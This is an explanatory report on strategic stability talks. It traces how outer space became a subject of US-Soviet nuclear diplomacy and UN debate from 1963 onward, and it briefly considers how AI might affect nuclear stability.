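# Cyber and outer space on strategic stability agendas, and what the record predicts for artificial intelligence

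## Strategic stability talks and how a new subject enters them

Strategic stability talks are regular official meetings in which nuclear powers discuss the forces and actions that could lead to nuclear war between them. The United States and the Soviet Union began the best-known series in 1969, to limit long-range missiles and the defences against them. Governments have since tried to bring other fields of military rivalry into such talks, or into the United Nations bodies that work alongside them. Outer space came first, followed by cyber operations (UN diplomats use the term information and communications technologies, or ICT). Since 2024, some governments have been trying to add artificial intelligence (AI).

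Few of these talks are running in December 2026. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, as Xiaodon Liang reported in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal two- or three-way talks would start, according to the newspaper Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The American–Russian strategic stability dialogue met three times under President Biden before Washington broke it off over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia and China still consult each other. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and Russia Hold a New Round of Consultation on Strategic Stability* (2026), announced a round in Beijing on 3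 February.

### What stability means

The closest thing to an agreed definition of strategic stability comes from a joint statement that the United States and the Soviet Union issued on 1 June 1990 about the talks that would follow their first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). They undertook to seek agreements that "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike", improve the survivability of nuclear forces and settle a proper relationship between offensive and defensive arms (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). A force is survivable if enough of it would come through an attack to strike back. These are aims rather than a definition, but the Russian arms control scholar Arbatov (2022) interprets them as defining strategic stability as a relationship between nuclear rivals in which neither has an incentive to strike first, and this interpretation has become common.

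A simple case shows where the incentive to strike first comes from. Suppose North keeps 100 nuclear bombers on two airfields, while South keeps 100 missiles on submarines that nobody can find. In a crisis, South's leaders must estimate the probability *p* that North will attack. If they strike first, they destroy all but five of the bombers and suffer five nuclear explosions in return. If they wait, they can expect 100*p* explosions. If they count only these explosions, striking first is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in twenty.

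North's leaders can make the same calculation. Attacking would not spare their country, because South's submarines would survive, but North's bombers are useless unless they take off before South's missiles land. North's leaders therefore have a reason to launch at the first warning, true or false, and that readiness raises *p*. If North put its weapons on submarines too, South would suffer 100 explosions after striking first and 100*p* after waiting, so South would never gain by striking first. North's leaders could also wait out a doubtful alarm.

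In the early 1950s, the analyst Albert Wohlstetter calculated that 120 Soviet atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers that the United States planned to move to overseas bases in a war. Michael Gerson recounts this in Colby and Gerson's collection *Strategic Stability* (2013). Wohlstetter later compared two vulnerable forces to a Western gun duel, in which whoever waits is killed. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that he was glad the Soviets were protecting their missiles, some asked why he did not prefer an enemy open to attack. He answered that an enemy who felt vulnerable might shoot first.

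In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and his co-author Morton Halperin added the condition that the balance be "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations", in a passage quoted in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the START talks. A balance that a false alarm could upset does not meet that condition. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar writing in Colby and Gerson, points out that models like the sum above leave out emotion, bad advice and miscalculation, and that fear of a first strike is only one possible cause of nuclear war. He would still reserve the term for that cause, because different causes need different remedies. For example, hiding missiles helps against fear of a first strike but does little when a weak state threatens nuclear use because it expects to lose a conventional war.

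Governments have used the term more loosely. Acton counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 American nuclear policy review, which never defined them. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the Reagan administration applied the word in the START talks mainly to heavy Soviet missiles, while Moscow applied it to American missile defences and high-accuracy weapons. Russia and China still use it much as the Soviets did. In a joint statement reported in CGTN's *Joint statement* (2025), they called the link between offensive and defensive arms the core principle of strategic stability and criticised the American "Golden Dome" missile defence plan, which includes interceptors in orbit, for violating that principle.

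China's use of the term can be much broader. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi both adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese foreign minister then said it covered respect for China's "core interests", including Taiwan, while the White House's account did not mention Taiwan (Liu, *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*). A broad definition makes it easy to include a new subject in strategic stability but harder to agree on anything about it. Ryabkov favours a broad definition, and in November 2026 he called it rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing.

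### Satellites, networks and algorithms

Even the narrow definition covers more than missiles. North's submarines protect it only if its leaders learn that an attack is under way and can get an order through. They depend on early warning systems, the satellites and radars that detect launches, to learn of the attack, and on command and control systems to send the order. If South could blind the satellites or cut the radio link, North's missiles would survive but nobody could fire them, and North would be as vulnerable as it was with its bombers on the airfield.

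An antisatellite (ASAT) weapon, which is any means of damaging, disabling or destroying a satellite, threatens these links. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, drew on workshops with technical and policy specialists to describe how hard such threats are to interpret. Debris from a weapons test can wreck a satellite by accident, but a state could also stage a test to disguise a deliberate attack on a command satellite, and a spacecraft that can repair satellites can also be used to steal them.

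Computer networks pose a similar problem because an operator who finds an intruder in a command network usually cannot tell whether the intruder came to copy data or to disable the system. In a crisis, the two call for very different responses. Behrens (2024), in *Cyber Transparency and the Restoration of U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability*, also includes attacks on power grids and water supplies, since the United States in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a crippling attack on critical infrastructure. That danger is different from the disabling of a command system, and Acton's narrow definition would exclude it.

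AI could weaken strategic stability in two ways. It could analyze sensor data well enough to find submarines and mobile missiles, which would leave those forces vulnerable. It could also misread a warning. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, explains that machine learning needs many examples, and there are hardly any of a nuclear attack. AI has improved enormously since then, but that shortage remains. In 1983 a Soviet officer whose screens showed incoming American missiles judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack. An officer who trusted the computer more might have passed the alarm upwards. Bugos also allows that AI could steady a crisis by improving warning and treaty verification.

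### Treaty limits, confidence-building measures and norms

States that want to lower these risks can choose among instruments of very different strength. A treaty limit is a legally binding cap or ban, usually with some means of checking compliance. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union said the treaties they were planning would be checked through on-site inspections, cooperative measures and "national technical means", chiefly each side's own satellites. A limit restricts only what it covers. In 1972 the two governments capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both later deployed missiles that carried several warheads. That made a first strike more attractive, since one missile could now threaten several of the other side's missiles.

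A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Under the 1990 statement, for example, the two sides would tell each other every January, for as long as START lasted, how they planned to change their forces that year. Other examples are the hotline they set up after the Cuban missile crisis and the exchange of notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs). These round-the-clock offices in Washington and Moscow have handled arms control notifications since the late 1980s and later took on messages about cyber incidents. Such measures are quick and easy to agree on, but they depend on goodwill at the moment of use, and Bugos notes that a hotline doesn't help if the other side does not answer.

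A political norm is a shared standard of conduct without legal force, such as the rule that humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Some norms begin with one state's pledge that others then copy. A behaviour-based norm covers what states do rather than what equipment they own, which makes it useful for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes. For example, a state can promise not to create debris without giving up its rockets. Specialists at Bugos's workshops repeatedly doubted that governments would keep to norms in wartime. Even so, a norm gives other states an agreed basis for calling an act irresponsible.

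### Forums and their decision rules

Where states discuss a subject decides who can block it.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Anything from a statement to a treaty |
| Conference on Disarmament, Geneva | 65 states | Consensus | Draft treaties |
| First Committee of the UN General Assembly, New York | All UN members | Majority vote | Resolutions, which recommend but do not bind |
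| Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) | A small group of experts appointed by states | Consensus | A report with recommendations |
| Open-ended working group (OEWG) | Any UN member state | Consensus, in practice | A report with recommendations |

Consensus means that nobody formally objects, and an objection can block work at a different stage in each body. Members of the Conference on Disarmament need consensus even to adopt their yearly programme of work, so one government can stop a negotiation before it opens. In a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the experts may meet for a year or more and then publish nothing because one of them refuses the final text. A GGE's small membership makes a bargain easier to strike, but most states have no say in it. An open-ended working group (OEWG) lets every state take part, which increases the number of possible objectors.

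The First Committee works by majority, so its members can outvote every nuclear power, but the outvoted states can ignore the resolution. Majorities in the committee and the full Assembly can also guarantee a discussion by setting up a GGE or an OEWG, though a single state can prevent the group from issuing a report. This pattern recurs in both space and cyber diplomacy.

A bilateral dialogue has to satisfy only two governments, and they can discuss secret forces more privately, but either can end it by staying away. The bilateral and UN tracks are connected. The Soviet Union sent the 1990 statement to the Conference on Disarmament within weeks, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 90/06/19* (1990) shows. In October 2026 Ryabkov said that American and Russian arms control officials now met only occasionally, on the margins of the Conference, the First Committee and the General Assembly, as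 Mironov reported for Russian state television in *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности* (2026).

### Linkage

Linkage, which means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another, is as old as the talks themselves. In November 1958 experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies met in Geneva to study how to prevent surprise attack. The Americans wanted a technical discussion of inspection. The Soviets would discuss inspection only together with disarmament, and proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. They argued that inspection alone would at best give warning of an attack, and they wanted to make one impossible. Gerson writes in Colby and Gerson that the conference ended without agreement after less than six weeks.

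The Soviet demand was at least about the military balance, but states have also tied talks to disputes outside it. By 2024 Russia had ruled out strategic stability talks for as long as the United States supported Ukraine, according to Behrens. The Arms Control Association reports that China met American officials on nuclear arms control in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing arms transfers to Taiwan. A proposal on satellites or AI can fail in this way even if no one objects to it.

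A subject can also enter the talks through linkage, because a state that wants cuts in one field may have to accept talks on another in return. Moscow feared that American missile defences would intercept the Soviet missiles that survived a first strike, so it pressed for limits on defensive as well as offensive arms. In 1990 the two governments agreed to continue negotiating about "ABM and space" (ABM stands for antiballistic missile) in the same Geneva framework as offensive weapons.

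### Five tests of whether a subject has been added

Diplomats often say a subject is "on the agenda" after a communiqué mentions it once. Five tests give the phrase a more definite meaning. States need not pass them in order, since two governments can agree on a hotline before they hold regular meetings. Passing all five would not prove that the risk of war had fallen.

1. **States name the subject in an agreed text.** This is the cheapest test. In 1990 Washington and Moscow named the "development of new technologies" as a matter for their future talks, which committed them to no particular technology and no particular step.

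2. **It has its own meetings.** Officials who know the subject meet to discuss it, and do so more than once. A few minutes at a summit do not count, and nor does a single session like the American–Chinese one of November 2023.

3. **The meetings yield an agreed measure.** It may be a treaty limit, a confidence-building measure or a norm, but it must tell governments to do something, or to refrain from something, that an outsider could describe.

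4. **Governments use the measure when they need it.** For a hotline, that means a message in a real incident and a reply. Routine test calls show only that the line works. Outsiders often cannot check this, because governments keep such exchanges secret, so a lack of public evidence is not proof that nobody called.

5. **It survives a political break.** The American–Russian dialogue of 2021 and early 2022 did not outlast the invasion of Ukraine. A measure may do better than the talks that produced it, if officials go on sending notices or answering the line after their governments have stopped meeting.

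## Space in the American–Soviet nuclear talks, 1963–1991

A bomb test helped bring outer space into nuclear diplomacy. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation it left in orbit crippled several satellites, including Britain's first. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in space, in the atmosphere and under water. By 1972 Washington and Moscow had agreed on several more rules for space, and those rules lasted. Their later attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons, and then missile defences in orbit, produced no treaty.

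### Rules that cost neither side much

In October 1963 both governments backed a UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1967 they made the ban legally binding in the Outer Space Treaty. Article IV, as quoted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, bars the parties from placing in orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", installing such weapons on the Moon, or stationing them anywhere else in space. Arthur Goldberg, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told senators that "weapons of mass destruction" included any weapon that could lead to the same type of catastrophe as a nuclear one.

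The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* classes the Outer Space Treaty as a "nonarmament" treaty, one that keeps weapons out of a place they have not yet reached. Neither side gave up much, because a bomb in orbit is less useful than a missile in a silo. The missile can be launched at any time and arrives in about half an hour, while a bomb in low orbit passes within reach of a given city only a few times a day and is hard to repair. American officials asked whether they could verify other countries' compliance with a binding ban, according to The Space Review, an online journal of space policy. They accepted the ban anyway, and a government that cheated would have gained little.

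The Outer Space Treaty did not prohibit most ways of attacking a satellite. According to *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, Article IV does not cover weapons on the ground, conventional explosives in orbit, or nuclear interceptors that climb straight to their targets without entering orbit. The US Air Force kept such interceptors on Johnston Island in the Pacific from 1964 to 1970. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. Defense Secretary McNamara judged in November 1967 that less than a full orbit did not break the treaty. The two governments did not agree to ban these missiles until 1979, in the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II), which the United States never ratified.

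On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war. The Accidents Measures Agreement obliges each government to tell the other at once if it finds "signs of interference" with its missile warning systems or the communications that serve them. A companion agreement added American and Soviet satellite circuits to the hotline, which until then had been a teletype link over cable and radio. False alarms endangered both countries, and neither had to give up weapons to guard against them. The satellite circuits opened in 1978. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. The hotline had worked in a crisis, though the exchange did not change Soviet policy.

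The most valuable rule for satellites came in May 1972 with the first SALT agreements. These were the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. In the Interim Agreement, each government promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Article XII of the ABM Treaty contains the same promise (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Neither text mentions satellites, but both governments understood the phrase to include them.

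In the early 1960s Soviet diplomats called spying from orbit unlawful, but they dropped the objection once the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites. In 1972 Moscow still refused to admit foreign inspectors, so the United States would sign limits on missiles only if it could count them from above. The Soviet Union needed to count American missiles too, so each side protected its own satellites by leaving the other's alone. In a joint essay on verification, the American physicist Richard Garwin and the Soviet space scientist Roald Sagdeev described the ABM Treaty as the precedent for accepting satellite monitoring and banning interference with it. They also warned that the treaty needed a ban on space weapons to support it.

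The promise not to interfere with satellites covered only those that checked the SALT agreements, and only in peacetime. It did not ban building weapons that could destroy them. According to a 1978 report in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, most of the 1,500 military satellites launched by then fell outside the promise.

Disputes about compliance went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that could discuss complaints but not rule on them. In the autumn of 1975, strong infrared light from Soviet territory affected American warning satellites, and some press reports suggested a laser was the cause. The Pentagon traced the light to burning gas pipelines. *Violating SALT*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, later accused Moscow of jamming monitoring satellites and encrypting more than 90 percent of the test data from a new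 missile. This complaint was harder to settle. Encryption hides information but leaves the satellite working, and the 1972 agreements dealt with deliberate concealment in a separate clause. Neither government renounced the promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites in those years, and both wrote it into their later missile treaties.

### The antisatellite talks of 1978–1979

From 1968 to 1971 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that manoeuvred close to a satellite and exploded. It resumed testing in 1976. Carter responded in March 1977 by proposing that both countries give up the opportunity to destroy observation satellites, while the Pentagon added a threat by announcing that it was speeding up its own military space programmes.

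Carter's advisers found it hard to decide what to ask for. The State Department Office of the Historian's declassified *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that the committee wanted to ban the testing of antisatellite systems in space, and their use in peace or war. The committee also wanted to keep the right to test electronic warfare systems against satellites. Carter drew arrows to the two provisions and wrote "seems in conflict" in the margin. The committee ordered a study of whether to accept the Soviet lead or let both sides go on testing until they were level.

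The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern from January to February 1979, and in Vienna from April to June 1979. Their hardest disputes were over a halt to tests, the satellites of other countries, a right to attack "hostile" satellites, and the Space Shuttle.

By April 1979, the Soviet Union had tested an antisatellite weapon and the United States had not. In the Washington Post article *Soviets Ceased Antisatellite Testing 11 Months Ago*, George Wilson (1979) counted 14 Soviet exercises. The Pentagon did not expect to fly its own heat-seeking weapon before 1980. The United States proposed a one-year ban on tests. This suited Washington better than a permanent ban, which might have fixed the Soviet lead in place, because American engineers could keep working on the ground while Soviet tests in space stopped. Defense Secretary Harold Brown thought a one-year ban was feasible because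 neither side had tested in the past year. Some Pentagon and CIA specialists objected that there could be no balance until the American weapon had flown.

**Other countries' satellites.** Moscow did not want to promise safety to a nominally American satellite that China used. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, suggested a compromise in about March 1979 under which the agreement would protect any satellite launched by either side, as long as the side that launched it still shared in its use. By May he thought the two delegations were close to an understanding.

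Soviet negotiators wanted an exception for satellites engaged in hostile or "pernicious" activity. Vance's memorandum gives direct television broadcasting as an example of activity they might consider illegal. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria*, the chief American negotiator, Robert Buchheim, reported a long argument about the exception with his Soviet counterpart, Oleg Khlestov, on 4 May 1979.

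Khlestov reasoned that the treaty would ban every effective way of disabling a satellite and would have no end date. He argued that if a satellite began to do harm, a government might have minutes or hours to stop it, while withdrawing would take weeks or months. Buchheim replied that a state could frustrate a satellite's mission without touching the satellite. When Khlestov asked for examples, Buchheim told him to consult his own experts. Buchheim also found it hard to take seriously a threat that might appear without warning and destroy Cleveland at once. He said the Americans would see such a machine being built and there would be time to talk. His colleague General Bradburn made the strongest legal point, which was that a state that could lift the ban whenever it felt threatened would be as free to act as it would be without an agreement.

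The American and Soviet governments both accepted a right of self-defence in principle, and Vance had told Carter that the United States might want to keep that right against the Soviet weapon. They disagreed over whether a government could invoke it on its own judgement, without first consulting the other side. On 17 May Vance told the Soviet ambassador that an exception allowing this would make the agreement "hollow", according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. In the same conversation he welcomed the Soviet response on a test suspension and reported that the delegations had started a joint draft.

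NASA was building the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft that could approach a satellite, seize it and bring it back to Earth, and Soviet negotiators insisted that any agreement include it. *Arms Control in Outer Space*, published on New Paradigms Forum, the website of the former American arms control official Christopher Ford, cites this demand as one of the main obstacles and notes that the Soviet Union was developing its own shuttle. The Soviet worry had some basis, because equipment for rescuing a satellite could also capture one. But Washington would not accept limits on a civilian spacecraft that it also needed for launching verification satellites. Vance did not raise the Shuttle with the ambassador on 17 May, which suggests that he then saw the hostile-acts exception as the bigger problem.

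The third round ended on 15 June, the day Carter and Brezhnev opened their summit in Vienna. They signed SALT II there, but the antisatellite talks had produced no agreement. The delegations had agreed that either side could propose another meeting through diplomatic channels. Neither side formally withdrew, but the talks never resumed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. In April 1980 the Soviet Union tested its antisatellite weapon again.

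The Russian historians Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, put part of the blame on Washington, which in their view asked for Soviet concessions without offering anything of equal value. They add that the talks first stalled while both sides waited for the Senate to ratify SALT II. The American political scientist Donald Hafner, writing while the talks were suspended, thought the two sides had made important progress and that the prospects remained good.

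The declassified record partly supports both judgements. Washington was asking Moscow to stop testing a weapon that the United States had not yet matched. Yet in May 1979 a limited promise not to damage each other's satellites, with a pause in testing, was achievable, though the draft was left unfinished. Signing it in June might have mattered a good deal, because Carter and Reagan both kept to the unratified SALT II for years, on condition that Moscow did too, and they might have treated a signed antisatellite agreement the same way.

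### Missiles and space in one negotiation

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and included proposals for weapons in orbit. The ABM Treaty allowed research but forbade both sides to develop, test or deploy space-based defences. SDI revived Moscow's fear that American defences could stop the missiles it had left after a first strike. A laser able to hit missiles in flight could probably hit satellites too, so the problems of missile defence and antisatellite weapons had started to merge.

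Soviet delegates left the talks on strategic and intermediate-range missiles in late 1983, as new American missiles reached Western Europe. On 29 June 1984 the Soviet Union proposed separate talks on space for that September, with a moratorium on testing and deploying space weapons from the day they opened. It had already submitted draft space treaties to the United Nations in 1981 and 1983. The United States said it was ready to discuss antisatellite weapons but would also raise the suspended missile talks. The Soviets refused to combine the subjects, the Americans would not accept the moratorium, and the September talks did not take place.

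Within six months the two governments had nearly exchanged positions. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarizes Reagan's instructions to Secretary of State George Shultz for his January 1985 meeting with Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko: avoid a forum on space alone, protect SDI, and keep the strategic and intermediate-range issues separate. Gromyko now wanted all the issues linked. In a joint statement on 8 January, the two men agreed to talks on "space and nuclear arms", with all questions "considered and resolved in their interrelationship", and listed "strengthening strategic stability" among the aims.

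The American and Soviet delegations spent more than 14 hours on the text. Edward Rowny, one of the American delegates, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the hardest part was wording the aims of the talks on space. The Soviets wanted "preventing the militarization of space", a phrase that could have covered the military satellites both sides already used. The final text refers instead to an arms race in space.

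The Nuclear and Space Talks opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985 with one delegation from each country, divided into three groups.

| Group | American and Soviet negotiators in 1985 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms | John Tower and Viktor Karpov | START I, signed 31 July 1991 |
| Intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) | Maynard Glitman and Aleksei Obukhov | INF Treaty, signed 8 December 1987 |
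| Defence and space | Max Kampelman and Yuli Kvitsinsky | No treaty |

This structure let each side claim to have the negotiation it wanted. Washington could point to the separate groups, which it believed could reach separate agreements, while Moscow could point to the word "interrelationship", which Gromyko interpreted strictly. The Harvard Crimson's *Gromyko Assails US Star Wars Proposal* reported an interview in which he said it was impossible to consider strategic or intermediate-range weapons without considering space. He warned that the talks "would be blown up" if the United States failed to respect the agreement on preventing an arms race there. NZPA's *Moscow team arrives for Geneva parley* reported that Karpov repeated the joint statement almost word for word when he arrived in Geneva, while the American delegation's arrival statement did not mention space weapons.

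The two sides disagreed about the purpose of the defence and space group. Soviet negotiators wanted to stop SDI before it moved beyond laboratory research. Reagan instructed his negotiators to discuss how both countries might move to deterrence that relied more on defences. The veteran negotiator Paul Nitze had worked out a three-phase plan for such a move. According to the State Department historian James Graham Wilson's *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (2025), however, Nitze doubted SDI and wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, which he had helped to negotiate.

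### Reykjavik and the separation of the treaties

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader the day before the Geneva talks opened. He and Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, where Gorbachev presented a single package of proposals covering strategic missiles, intermediate-range missiles and missile defence. The two leaders and their advisers agreed to limit each side to 6,000 strategic warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. They also agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and allow each country 100 intermediate-range warheads elsewhere. On the second day, the leaders discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years, and then all nuclear weapons.

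Gorbachev would accept none of this without limits on SDI. He asked both countries to promise that for ten years they would stay in the ABM Treaty and test space-based defences only in laboratories. Reagan agreed to stay in the treaty for ten years, but only if he could continue the research, development and testing that his government believed it allowed, and deploy defences afterwards. He thought confining tests to laboratories would kill the programme. Neither man gave way, and because the offers formed a package, the agreed limits on missiles lapsed too.

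The plan to abolish ballistic missiles might have failed in Washington even if Gorbachev had dropped his condition. On 3 November Reagan ordered the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA to examine what it would involve. At a meeting in December the head of the army said that modernizing ground forces faster would cost $180 billion. The marine commandant said that ballistic missiles were what had really protected American allies. By April 1987 the Chiefs had concluded that the change was possible by 1996 with no added risk or with no added cost, "but not both", as Reagan's national security adviser put it. The smaller agreements on missiles did not face this objection.

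On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev took intermediate-range missiles out of the negotiating package that tied missile cuts to limits on SDI. Two weeks earlier the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, had argued at a Moscow conference that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts depend on SDI. Soviet scientists had also told their leaders that cheaper countermeasures could defeat an American defence. Gorbachev also had a more immediate reason, which was that an agreement would remove the American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. Negotiators finished the INF Treaty in a little over nine months. It eliminated both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres everywhere, whereas the Reykjavik formula would have let each side keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles.

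Negotiations on strategic arms took longer to separate from those on space. At their Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev told their negotiators to work out a commitment to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" for a period still to be agreed. They did not settle what testing the treaty allowed. In September 1989, Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said that Moscow would sign a strategic arms treaty without an agreement on defence and space. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its START documents dates the treaty's signing to 31 July 1991. START kept the Reykjavik limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, with complicated rules for counting them.

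Moscow no longer made the link a condition for signing START, but it had not abandoned it entirely. In June 1991 its negotiators stated for the record that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, or a serious violation of it, could give the Soviet Union grounds to withdraw from START.

### Whether linkage delayed the nuclear treaties

Some Americans thought SDI and arms control were incompatible. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* (1985), which argued the opposite, quotes Senator John Kerry as saying that "you cannot have SDI and arms control at the same time". Gorbachev held that nothing else would work unless the two sides prevented an arms race in space. Both treaties went ahead without a ban on SDI, so neither man was right in the long run. But the dates show that linkage delayed the INF Treaty. Its main terms were nearly ready at Reykjavik, but it could not progress until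 Gorbachev broke up the package in February 1987. A stronger version was ready for signature nine months later. The delay was at least the four and a half months between Reykjavik and the breakup of the package, and possibly more, since the negotiators had met in Geneva for a year and a half before the summit.

The case that linkage delayed agreement is weaker for START. Almost two years passed between Shevardnadze's concession and the signing, and negotiators spent much of that time on cruise missiles, mobile missiles and inspections. Linkage was one cause of the five-year gap after Reykjavik, but probably not the largest.

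A counterargument is that Moscow would not have returned to Geneva without space on the agenda. Time's *Laying Down a Tough Line*, written shortly before the January 1985 meeting, reported that the Kremlin was interested only in a deal that traded missile cuts for an end to SDI. Washington wanted missile cuts and had refused talks on space alone, so a joint negotiation gave each government something it wanted, as the text agreed in January 1985 shows. But other pressures also pushed Moscow to return. Reagan had won a second term, and the Soviet walkout had failed to stop the American deployments in Europe. Linking the two subjects had also prevented talks only months earlier, when Washington insisted on discussing missiles alongside space and Moscow refused.

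On balance, linkage helped the two governments restart negotiations in 1985 and then made it harder to finish them. The agreements came when each subject could be settled separately. Much of the pressure on Gorbachev to reach a deal came from sources other than linkage, and the progress made at Reykjavik was not lost when the summit collapsed. By May 1987, according to papers at the Reagan Library, American negotiators in each of the three groups had their own instructions based on what Reagan had proposed at Reykjavik.

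The talks achieved far less on space itself. The defence and space group met for years, longer than any earlier talks on space weapons, but it produced no limit on SDI and no protection for satellites beyond the promise of 1972. Once Moscow stopped holding up START, it had little left with which to press Washington for a limit. The group had still not agreed on a treaty when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

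## The United Nations debate on an arms race in space, 1981–2019

In August 1981, two years after its antisatellite talks with the United States had lapsed, the Soviet Union asked the United Nations General Assembly for a separate agenda item on space weapons and supplied a draft treaty. The Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament had already called for negotiations "to prevent an arms race in outer space", and diplomats adapted that phrase to name the new item the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS). They debated PAROS in New York and Geneva for the next 38 years without beginning to negotiate a treaty.

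### Two resolutions on one day

On 9 December 1981 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions that asked for different treaties. Western governments wanted "an effective and verifiable agreement to prohibit anti-satellite systems" and sponsored *Prevention of an arms race in outer space* (1981), which passed by 129 votes to none with 13 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a treaty against stationing weapons of any kind in space and drafted *Conclusion of a Treaty on the Prohibition of the Stationing of Weapons* (1981).

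Each side was trying to ban what the other had or might soon have. Western governments wanted to protect objects in space, and the Soviet Union had a tested antisatellite weapon while the United States did not. The Soviet bloc wanted protection from objects in space, and Soviet allies were worried about American technology. *Alternative Approaches and Indicators for the Prevention of an Arms Race* (Silverstein, Porras and Borrie, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that Bulgaria, Byelorussia and Hungary named lasers, particle beams and the Space Shuttle as concerns.

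Some non-aligned states proposed merging the two texts so that the negotiators in Geneva would not receive two sets of instructions. The main sponsors refused, according to *The CD and PAROS* (Meyer, 2011), whose author was Canada's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament from 2003 to 2007. A year after the refusal, the Assembly asked the Geneva negotiators to give priority to "the prevention of an arms race in outer space". *Conference on Disarmament* (Hitchens, 2012) describes the wording as a compromise between the two resolutions. Both camps could vote for it because it left open which weapons a treaty would ban.

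### A committee without a mandate to negotiate

The Conference on Disarmament put PAROS on its agenda in 1982, and its members then argued for three years about what a committee on the subject should do. The Soviet bloc and the Group of 21, the caucus of non-aligned members, wanted the committee to negotiate a treaty, while Western governments wanted it to study the issues first. In December 1984 the Assembly called for a committee that would work towards negotiations. The vote was 150 to none, with only the United States abstaining, according to UNIDIR's *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space* (1991).

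On 29 March 1985 the Conference set up an ad hoc committee to examine PAROS "as a first step at this stage, through substantive and general consideration". Many delegations understood this to mean that the exploratory stage would end with the 1985 session and negotiations would begin in 1986. Western delegations expected exploration to continue until it was complete. Renewing the committee each year and strengthening its mandate both required consensus, so the states that preferred discussion kept the committee from negotiating by refusing to agree to a stronger mandate.

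The Conference's rules allowed its committees to negotiate. In the same years, its committee on chemical weapons had authority to negotiate and produced the Chemical Weapons Convention. The space committee lacked that authority because the United States and its allies did not consent to it.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Prevention of an Arms Race* (1985) gives the arguments without naming the countries that made them, though some are easy to identify. The delegation that defended the Strategic Defense Initiative as a research programme was plainly the American one. It would discuss space only in ways consistent with its bilateral talks with Moscow, which had opened 17 days before the Conference agreed to set up the committee. Other delegations argued that members first had to establish what existing law allowed, since they had no common understanding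 even of "peaceful purposes" or "militarization". Their opponents replied that only the parties to a treaty could interpret it, and that ambiguities should be resolved in negotiations.

The committee received several specific proposals. One was to extend the American–Soviet promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites to cover other countries' satellites. Another was to ban weapons that could reach high orbits. Nobody had tested such a weapon, and the satellites in those orbits did more than most to steady the nuclear balance. Some delegations also suggested "rules of the road" for spacecraft.

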